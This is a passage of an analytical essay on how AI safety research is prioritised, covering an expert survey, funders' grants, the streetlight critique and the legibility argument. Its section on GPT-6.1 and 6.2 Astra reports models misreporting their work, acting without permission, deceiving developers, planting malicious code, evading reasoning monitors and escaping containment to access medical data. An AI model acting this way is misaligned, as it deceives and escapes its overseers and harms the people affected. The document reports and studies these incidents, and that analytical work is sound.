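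A commenter on Altair's essay objects that successes like Turing's are a biased sample, because people forget the far larger number of elegant theories that turned out not to describe the world. Computation may also be unusually easy to capture in mathematics, and nobody knows whether agency is. The commenter adds that researchers can test their theories on humans and current AI models, which behave like agents in some ways but not others. If a theory explains nothing about either, there seems to be little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI.

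Another reader defended Altair with a list of basic concepts that began as pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines, and remarked that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that those ideas became established only after people had checked them against observations. The list shows that thinking without experiments can be worthwhile even if most of it comes to nothing, but it does not support Altair's stronger claim that experiments on existing models would be irrelevant. Researchers can measure how closely trained AI systems behave like the agents in the theory. If the resemblance is poor and stays poor as the systems improve, there would be much less reason to treat theorems about ideal agents as a prerequisite. Logical uncertainty would still matter, because any system with limited time has to reason under it.

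## What do experts rank highest, and do they favour what is easy?

Most arguments about prerequisites come from people with their own research programme to defend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed a wider group. For *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), it divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Fifty-three did, about one in ten. Roughly half of those who described their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

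The invitations went first to the lead authors of papers that exemplified each area. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

- importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage;
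- tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They ranked 76 areas and left out 29 that had too few ratings, including every area in fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability.

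| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive or persuade people, scheme, or know their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
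| 4 | Tools for overseeing what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
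| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of these areas involve measuring what AI systems can do or monitoring what they do. Researchers in the top-ranked area look for patterns that would let them predict a large model's abilities from the performance of smaller ones. One respondent worried that such forecasts might also help developers make AI more capable, which could offset the benefit to safety.

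Theoretical research generally ranked low. Decision theory came 53rd, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. Mathematical work on why deep learning succeeds took the last three places. The study of how training reaches one solution among many ranked lowest, with a promise score of 4.67. Theory aimed at a practical need did better, and the theoretical foundations of evaluation came 24th.

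O'Brien and colleagues also list nine areas whose importance most exceeds their tractability. Six are about security. Controlling who can access a model's internal parameters, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The other three are the study of how language models reason, eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check for themselves), and a training method in which weaker AI systems help teach stronger ones. So the important but hard problems are mostly expensive engineering, and only a few are conceptual puzzles of the kind that MIRI worked on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for the security work.

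### How far the ranking depends on tractability

The exact order near the top means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have come third, and if one had given it a 3, it would have come sixth. The paper's list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains an error. It is supposed to include only areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but the eleventh and twelfth entries, on the safety of interacting agents and on how language models reason, scored 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability. Under the paper's rule, the areas ranked 16th and 19th, on communication between agents and on accommodating people with different values, should replace them.

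The general preference for evaluation has better support. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, more than rated any other area, and they agreed closely. Evaluation methods in general came 14th, rated by 14 or 15 people who also agreed closely.

Tractability, which respondents judged by what $10 million could achieve in two years, makes a large difference to where some problems rank. Eight respondents gave eliciting latent knowledge 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, for a promise score of 13.8 and 39th place, in the middle of the ranking. With a tractability of 4.25, it would have scored 18.06 and tied for ninth. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, and say they chose those definitions to be useful to people who must spend money soon.

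Agent foundations would rank low even if difficulty were ignored. In a ranking by importance alone, eliciting latent knowledge would rise from 39th to joint 19th, but decision theory would only rise from 53rd to 51st and embedded agency from 59th to 58th. The ten or eleven people who rated these two areas had chosen theory as a category they knew, and they gave them 3.7 and 3.55 for importance. On average, they thought agent foundations was less likely to prevent severe harm than most other technical work.

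However, the survey's definition of importance may have hidden what supporters of agent foundations value most. Research that might prevent an accident with 200 deaths and research that might prevent human extinction can both score 5, so anyone who values agent foundations because it might prevent extinction could not show how much more important they think that is. The highest and lowest importance scores in the survey differ by a factor of only 2.5, far less than problems can differ in importance.

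O'Brien and colleagues left neglectedness out of their calculation. In principle, their tractability question already accounts for it, because the question concerns a fixed sum and $10 million goes further in a small field. By a rough count from September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations. Around 100 were at organisations that mainly test models, 120 at ones that mainly study the inner workings of models, and 8 at ones for agent foundations. The count assigns each organisation to a single category and misses many academics. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 20 people for two years. That would increase the staff of the testing organisations by a fifth and more than triple the staff in agent foundations. Respondents still gave decision theory 3.2 for tractability and embedded agency 3.09, barely above neutral. They may have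 doubted that tripling the effort would help, or they may not have considered the size of each field, which the survey didn't mention.

The ranking does not include governance, although the same count found about 490 people at organisations that do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The ranking therefore cannot show whether the best technical area is a better choice than a good policy project.

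Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the respondents were anonymous. The researchers asked people to rate only the areas they knew, hoping to spread any such bias evenly. That works only if specialists in every field are about equally enthusiastic about their own, and they may not be. The three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest marks in the survey.

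### What official bodies and funders choose

Official bodies have also set priorities, usually by discussion instead of scoring. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers compiled research proposals from existing reports, sent a draft to the participants and revised it several times. The document lists three needs that had grown over the previous year: preventing and preparing for misuse, making models safe when anyone can download them, and testing and controlling AI systems that can evade oversight. Much of this matches the IAPS ranking. Both include harder tests of cyber abilities and studies of how much a model helps people trying to make biological weapons.

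The two lists differ on "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. IAPS respondents gave the area that includes unlearning 3 for importance and 3 for tractability, and it ranked 67th. Casper and colleagues recommend unlearning for biological security, child safety and downloadable models. They estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, and users can easily remove ordinary safeguards from them. This danger has grown since early 2025, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Casper and colleagues don't score their recommendations, so they can include a hard problem without saying what should get less money to make room for it.

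One of the larger public funds deliberately departed from prevailing opinion. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and supports research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. The organisers concentrated on areas they thought the AI safety community "currently underrates", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available. They still considered tractability, because they judged proposals partly on feasibility.

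Some of this money went to the kind of theory that IAPS respondents ranked last. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* explains why the institute cares about it. Training examples determine how a model behaves only on similar inputs. Countless different models would fit the examples equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and some might act well in every test and harmfully after release. Which one developers get depends on choices such as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. If theorists could predict the effects of these choices, developers could intervene during training instead of inspecting the finished model.

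Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received a grant to study an optimiser whose results follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test whether this predictability lets them steer training towards safer models. Another grant went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. The group models how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could shape its behaviour by making it forget things.

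Three survey respondents rated the area closest to Silverstein and Ganguli's project, based on a one-sentence description that did not mention deceptive models. Their low ratings may reflect O'Brien and colleagues' description as much as the area's potential to improve safety. However, the UK fund's choices are not a lasting commitment. According to the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

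Private money has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and about twice as much in 2025. The head of its AI safety grantmaking expects the 2026 total to pass $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which runs experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, received $68 million over three years. O'Brien and colleagues had named Epoch as an example of work in their top-ranked area. But Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that combines theory with experiments. It also gave $10 million to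 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of learning. Their launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says they want principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. For example, they hope to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour very unlikely if training goes on long enough. Such proofs need simplifying assumptions, because nobody has managed one for neural networks like those in use.

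One such method is debate, in which AI models argue for different answers and a human judges the arguments. Theorists may be able to show that honesty is the best strategy when both debaters play perfectly. That result doesn't help if ordinary training never produces perfect play, so Resolution's researchers want to combine game theory with learning theory.

Resolution's founders also argue that no large organisation for alignment theory existed before theirs, and that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They chose not to join a company partly because they expected to be drawn towards the same urgent, practical work.

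These grants show that at least two funders value alignment theory more highly than respondents to the IAPS survey valued the theory it covered. The funders' opinions aren't independent, however, because Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI, and several of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project. The $160 million is a lot for theory, but it is less than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

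### The streetlight charge

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who had argued for a full theory of agency, made a harsher criticism in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that most alignment researchers are searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. This mistake is called the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

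Wentworth explains why people gather around easy problems mainly by selection, and illustrates this with two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He produces some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer, but anyone can see that he has produced something. Over many such careers, the field fills up with people like Bob, even if everyone is honest and sensible. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones, since selection would draw people to them whether or not they mattered.

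He applies the same reasoning to AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI can consult two safety experts, one who thinks racing is incompatible with safety and one whose views leave some room for racing. The company adopts the second expert's view as policy, in a version even more favourable to racing.

Selection doesn't explain why individual newcomers also drift towards easier problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which he calls flinching. His example is a third researcher, Carol, who is studying how to elicit latent knowledge when she notices that someone could tamper with the sensors. If the readings look normal, nobody learns that anything went wrong, and the usual cycle of finding and fixing faults breaks down. She briefly wonders whether a method could work without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and turns back to something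 easier.

In Wentworth's account, Carol finds a justification only afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption, say that partial progress will help, or say that her work is for near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider the question, because her colleagues treat the work as useful. As evidence that the reflex is common, he mentions a workshop in which people had to plan solutions to a puzzle game before trying them. Participants reliably assumed away the difficult part.

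Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. Many newcomers had come through university effective altruism clubs, and he thought typical science and engineering students lacked the skill to work out how to start on the hardest problems. He wanted people at roughly the level of a physicist a few years past a PhD, working in a community largely separate from the existing field.

Wentworth's essay assumes that researchers are looking in the wrong place and refers readers to other essays for the argument, including one in which Soares reviews plans that he thought missed the hard part. The theory of flinching is difficult to test, because Wentworth treats the reasons researchers give as rationalisations, even those that could be correct. For example, partial progress sometimes does help.

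His main example, debate, is also questionable. In the IAPS survey, debate ranked 32nd, scoring 4.1 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, while eliciting latent knowledge ranked 39th, scoring 4.25 and 3.25. The people who rated debate did not consider it particularly easy. Irving helped develop debate and now leads the organisation with the largest grant for rigorous alignment research, so people who agree that the field neglects hard problems can still disagree about which problems those are.

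### The replies

A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that much of what Wentworth calls a streetlight effect is researchers correctly prioritising by tractability. This follows from the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula if more effort would solve almost none of the hard problem. On this view, Alice was right to move to governance, and Bob was right to continue if his results were worth having.

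But a few months of work by one newcomer is weak evidence of what further effort would achieve. Research on some problems produces nothing for years and then a great deal. Funders who judge tractability by how soon results appear will underestimate it most for these problems. The survey's two-year limit has the same drawback.

The same reviewer said that Wentworth had some facts wrong, including the technical background of researchers at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field. If they are more skilled than he assumed, his account of recruitment is much weaker. The reviewer also pointed out that the field was growing every year, including the theoretical approaches that Wentworth favours, so a "postmortem" was premature. The reviewer saw most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers did not share Wentworth's taste for physics-like methods. However, the story of Alice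 and Bob doesn't depend on how clever either of them is, so errors about recruitment don't undermine it.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If so, the proportion of weak papers is weak evidence of whether alignment research will succeed. It matters more whether the few people with promising ideas about hard problems can keep working on them. Wentworth's model suggests that they cannot, because Alice leaves, but it applies only where funding depends on early results. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Resolution's money is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. A large organisation led by well-known scientists can get such terms more easily than a newcomer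 like Alice.

A more sympathetic reviewer found the ideas of selection and flinching insightful but disagreed that researchers should always aim at the central problem. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed curiosity and judgement can do excellent alignment work by following their interests, and that the field might do better to seek a deep scientific understanding than to attack one large problem. If that is right, researchers should not choose problems by a promise score or by Wentworth's idea of the bottleneck. Funders would find this advice hard to apply, because curiosity leads to many dead ends and they have to judge in advance whose curiosity to trust.

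### How to tell bias from sound choice

Wentworth and his first reviewer both think that many researchers choose problems they can make progress on. That choice could reflect a bias towards easy problems or a sensible use of effort, and counts of papers or people can't show which. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities in general and 6 on testing for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, although IAPS respondents ranked tests for weapons knowledge second.

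The published IAPS ratings also can't settle whether experts favour what is easy, but the areas rated more tractable tend to be rated more important. Average importance is 4.3 among the 17 areas with a tractability of 4 or more, and 3.4 among the 14 with a tractability of 3 or less. This could be because people who avoid hard problems persuaded themselves that whatever they could do was important. But the easier areas may really be more important, or respondents who liked an area may have rated it higher on both questions.

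A better survey could distinguish between these explanations. One group could rate only importance and another only tractability, so that judgements of feasibility didn't affect the importance ratings. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents to name their own fields, which would let analysts compare how insiders and outsiders rate the same area. If one group of outsiders still tended to rate an area as more important when a separate group of outsiders rated it as more tractable, flinching would be a less likely explanation.

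The tractability ratings are also predictions that someone can check. In March 2027, two years after the survey ended, independent reviewers could find out which areas have received about $10 million since the survey and how far each has advanced. If low-rated areas advanced about as much as high-rated ones, experts' sense of what is feasible would be a poor guide to priorities. The new grants for theory make this comparison easier, because low-rated areas would otherwise have had little money to make progress with.

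Funders could test Wentworth's selection model by scoring projects for visible output after one year, then asking other reviewers after five years which results later safety work had used. If early output predicted later use, funders would be right to keep funding researchers like Bob. Otherwise, they should give people working on hard problems more time before judging them. The 41 proposals that the UK fund shortlisted but did not support would make a useful comparison group, since some of those researchers probably found money elsewhere.

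Alice's reasons for leaving also matter. She may leave after showing that every approach she knows must fail, which saves others the trouble if she publishes it, or she may leave with untried ideas because her grant has run out, which is a loss to the field. A count of researchers would not distinguish these cases, so training programmes could record which problem each newcomer starts on and ask those who switch why.

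## Can solving a tractable problem make the overall risk worse?

If Wentworth is right about the streetlight effect, a lot of alignment research is wasted. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that some of it may even do harm. In his terms, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share, so leaders may well go ahead without a solution. He grants that most problems lie somewhere in between. His argument has four steps:

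1. Leaders hold back advanced AI while safety problems that they understand remain open.
2. Researchers who solve one of these problems remove a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner.
3. That leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders do not understand, which were never holding anything back.
4. Work on a well-understood problem may therefore do little good or even raise the total risk, much as work on making AI more capable can.

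The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula has no term for this harm, so a problem could score well on all three factors and still be a bad choice.

Wei Dai found the argument while trying to explain why he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but he concluded that he really wanted them to work on the problems that leaders overlook.

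### Problems that leaders overlook

Legible problems are easy to name. Most AI companies would not release a model that openly wished for human extinction or helped any user who asked to build a biological weapon. Wei Dai at first declined to give examples of the other kind, because people who find a problem obscure tend to dismiss it. So many readers asked that he published a list five days later, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. It includes these:

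- Human morality often comes out of competition for status, which amplifies random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. An AI system that faithfully served such a morality could do great harm.
- AI may give some people enormous power, for instance over settlements in space or vast virtual worlds. That could corrupt their values, or reveal that their values were never good.
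- AI systems may manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it.
- Advanced AI may make it so easy to coordinate that larger organisations keep gaining an advantage over smaller ones, until resources and power are concentrated in a few.

A company could solve alignment in the narrow sense, so that its systems did exactly what users wanted, and still face all of these problems. For this reason, Wei Dai also criticised MIRI's public campaign, which focuses on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though the other problems would remain.

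One reader replied that people could leave most of the philosophical problems until after they had built advanced AI, if the AI accepted correction. But the reader added that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct it. Even if philosophers found the right answers and developers built them in, public pressure could force a change to wrong ones. Postponing the problems therefore works only if people can trust whoever controls the system, and two items on the list are reasons to doubt that.

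Wei Dai concludes that making obscure problems understandable is worth more than solving either visible or obscure ones. Solving a visible problem brings deployment forward, while the solution to an obscure one may never get into a finished product because leaders don't see the need for it. Funders and researchers tend to miss the same problems, so explaining these problems may attract people to work on them.

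This implies, oddly, that a researcher who gets leaders to take an obscure problem seriously should then consider leaving it, because solving it would then bring deployment closer while other obscure problems were still open. But leaders usually come to understand a problem gradually, and a commenter pointed out that partial solutions are a good way to help them understand it.

Compiling the list left Wei Dai rather hopeless about explaining all the problems on it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* ends by suggesting that it may be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see, and that they should not make large decisions based only on the ones they can. He also hoped that future AI advisers might explain the problems, if they were good enough at philosophy.

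### What a year of delay is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on whether leaders would really wait. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving an obscure problem, and that deploying advanced AI without the solution would be catastrophic. The chance that they solve it in time is

deployment after five years: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

deployment after four years: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

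If a visible problem is the only reason leaders wait through year five to deploy, solving it in year four reduces the chance of a good outcome by about seven percentage points. If leaders would deploy in year four anyway, solving it does not lower that chance and prevents whatever harm the problem would have done.

Nobody knows in advance which of these is true. Let h be the probability that leaders would wait until year five, by which time somebody solves the visible problem anyway. Let v be the probability that the visible problem causes a catastrophe if they deploy without a solution. The chance of a good outcome is then

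visible problem solved by year four: 0.34

visible problem still open in year four: h × 0.41 + (1 − h) × 0.34 × (1 − v)

Solving it early is better if v is greater than about 0.19 × h ÷ (1 − h). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for three independent obscure problems, all of which must be solved before deployment.

| Chance that leaders would wait (h) | Danger above which an early solution helps, one obscure problem | The same, three obscure problems |
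|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 57% | never helps |
| 0.9 | never helps | never helps |

The argument is therefore much stronger if, as Wei Dai believes, AI could go wrong in many separate ways. But it is weak if leaders will rarely wait.

The value of his positive advice depends on the same probability. Suppose someone explains the obscure problem so well that leaders have an even chance of refusing to deploy until researchers solve it, however long that takes. The chance of a solution in time rises from 41% to 70%. Doubling the researchers' yearly chance of success, to 20%, would raise it only to 67%. But if leaders never wait, the explanation helps only by attracting more researchers. Anyone who dismisses the warning because companies will deploy regardless should therefore also expect less from explaining problems to those companies.

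### Critch's version

Five years earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar argument about one research area, "out of distribution robustness". Researchers in this area try to make AI systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training, such as when a self-driving car trained in sunshine has to drive in snow. Technology companies need this reliability to sell many of their products, so they have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. Critch expected that further progress would mostly help them deploy more AI sooner.

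In the discussion that followed, Christiano pointed out that this assumes a company releases a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, such as working 99% of the time. Better research then brings the release forward without making the product more reliable. But a company might release when reliability and speed together are good enough, in which case better research would give customers a more reliable, slower product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in decisions about real-world technology that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. On that view, progress would move deployment a bit earlier and leave the product about as safe as before.

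This probably applies more to self-driving cars than to chatbots, which still regularly made up facts when companies released them. Critch's conclusion is also milder than Wei Dai's. He said only that robustness research had little direct value for humanity's long-term future, and he did not want people to fear it for shortening timelines.

Critch rated ten areas of AI research in this way, with scores out of ten that he called entirely subjective. Helpfulness is how much contributions to the area would reduce the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Educational value is how much a person learns from the work that is useful for thinking about such risks. Neglect is how little attention the area gets, which he estimated for 2015 and 2020 and predicted for 2030. Six of the areas show how far the scores can differ:

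| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's wishes into one decision) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability for AI systems and their makers | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

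Critch kept educational value separate instead of multiplying the scores into a total, so he could recommend that students spend time in an area whose results he did not consider very useful. He gave agent foundations the highest score for educational value of the ten areas because he thought it did the most to question faulty assumptions behind other safety work. Its score of 3 for helpfulness is an average of good and bad possibilities. Work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but a precise understanding of how people make decisions might also help advertisers control public opinion.

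Robustness research also teaches people to think about the gap between the reliability that tests can show and the reliability that AI systems may need. Suppose AI systems will perform some operation a million times, and a single failure could be disastrous. To be even 55% sure that no failure occurs, people need to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation. A thousand successful trials cannot give them that confidence, especially if the world is changing.

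Critch gave his highest ratings to areas where he expected governments and the public to make demands of AI companies over the following 10 to 30 years. Laws usually require only what seems technically possible. If a method for meeting a demand is still ten years of research away, companies can call the demand unreasonable. That is harder to do when the method already exists. A solution to a visible problem can therefore slow down the companies that have not adopted it, which is the opposite of the effect that worries Wei Dai. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone turns the solution into a requirement.

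### Would leaders really wait?

Many of the replies to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* disputed the first step of its argument. One commenter recalled that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them that it carried a 20% chance of catastrophe. Wei Dai answered that his argument would then apply only to the problems that actually stop a release. That keeps the argument valid, but researchers now need to know which problems these are, and they cannot tell just from how easy a problem is to understand.

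Carlsmith's own job is an example. A critic of the essay thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor "model spec", the document that describes how its AI models should behave. If the critic is right, the document would be worse without Carlsmith's work, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. In the example above, h would then be close to zero for this problem, even though everyone at the company understands it.

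Visible problems can also kill people. One reader said that after reading the essay they cared slightly less about preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents to the IAPS survey had ranked tests for this danger second of 76 areas. The reader's change of mind makes sense only if this preventive work would bring deployment forward by much. It probably would not for models that anyone can download, because many developers release them and one cautious company cannot hold back the rest.

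The strongest reason to continue practical work may be that solving obscure problems depends on it. Christiano defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on these grounds. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. As Wei Dai restates it, Christiano argued that researchers who learn to align present models gain knowledge and skills they will need to align systems too advanced for people to supervise. Wei Dai doubted that aligning those systems depends so heavily on aligning present ones, and suggested looking for still more obscure problems that would be safer to work on.

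Wentworth instead objected to RLHF because he thought it made the obscure problems themselves worse. He did not explain how RLHF would do this, but one possibility is that people can reward only what they see, so training removes the signs of a fault and leaves the cause. He was not very worried that RLHF hastened deployment, and he was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond to it badly. Wei Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth's objection is easier to test than Wei Dai's, because researchers can check whether a training method hides faults without predicting what a chief executive will do.

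Timing also matters. Wei Dai compares visible and obscure problems assuming they are equally tractable, but a problem often becomes both visible and tractable when someone first reproduces it in an experiment. The critic who discussed Carlsmith's job thought that safety work might be most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can try a remedy, watch it fail and try another. But the problem will be less neglected by then, which partly offsets this advantage.

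Some of this disagreement is about which problems leaders recognise. A commenter interpreted a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, as advice to work on problems that AI companies do not yet recognise but will by the time they deploy transformative AI. The solutions would then be ready when the companies wanted them. Wei Dai expects that leaders will still not recognise many philosophical problems by then, so he gives priority to explaining them.

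### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 provide some evidence about whether leaders wait. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

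Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI was giving up something customers wanted. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

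This supports the first step of Wei Dai's argument. OpenAI's leaders understood a fault and held back a valuable product because of it. They learned of the fault from alignment tests, and the IAPS respondents rated testing among the most tractable kinds of work. So a tractable project can delay deployment by exposing a problem, even if another project speeds up deployment by removing that problem.

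On November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. A supporter of Wei Dai could say that researchers removed the reason to wait by improving the test results, but OpenAI had not solved the underlying problem. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work.

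GPT-6 Astra was not a safe standard. On the day OpenAI cancelled its successor, UK AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra had invented identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code, all in simulations. Jackson reports that it did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI seems to have refused to release a model clearly worse than the one already on sale, and to have accepted one that was about as good. A company with that policy can keep deploying more capable systems while the problem is unsolved, so solving it would not bring deployment forward by much.

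The safety report also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that since tests become more misleading over time, unchanged scores mean that developers are losing ground. OpenAI's leaders understood the problem and published these findings, but still released the model. This counts against the first step of Wei Dai's argument as he originally stated it. It doesn't count against his narrower version, which covers only problems that actually stop a release and so would not cover this one.

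The argument depends on how long OpenAI would have waited if its researchers had made no progress, and these two decisions cannot show that. Both also come from one company, which may have acted partly because customers dislike software that misreports its work. The decisions also don't show that anyone used the seven weeks to get closer to solving an obscure problem.

The delay may not have slowed AI development, because OpenAI kept the underlying model of GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for later versions. OpenAI had paused some development in August and September over similar concerns. Those pauses are better evidence that visible problems can slow development itself, but they were short. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argues that a short pause is worth surprisingly little if AI can go wrong in many independent ways, because it leaves most of the problems open.

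A model can also do damage before its release. Jackson describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI failed to contain AI agents, which then targeted outside organisations. In one incident, the agents accessed Australian government medical data. To prevent this kind of damage, researchers need a solution before the company trains or tests the model, rather than by the deployment date in the example above.

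Jackson praised the September decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were behind and had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. Governments could instead decide which models are safe enough to release. If a rule bound every company, an unsolved problem would be much more likely to delay all of them. Wei Dai's warning would also become more relevant, because solving the problems named in the rule would allow every company to deploy, even if problems that its drafters overlooked remained unsolved.

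## Is governance or social science a better use of effort than technical alignment?

The choice between governance and technical alignment depends mostly on importance and tractability. Neglectedness gives little reason to prefer either, since technical and non-technical organisations have roughly similar numbers of people. Many people assume that rules binding every AI company are easier to get than solutions to alignment. In Wentworth's story about the streetlight effect, Alice gives up on a hard alignment problem and moves to technical governance, and MIRI made a similar move in 2023. However, not everyone who studies governance thinks its problems are easier.

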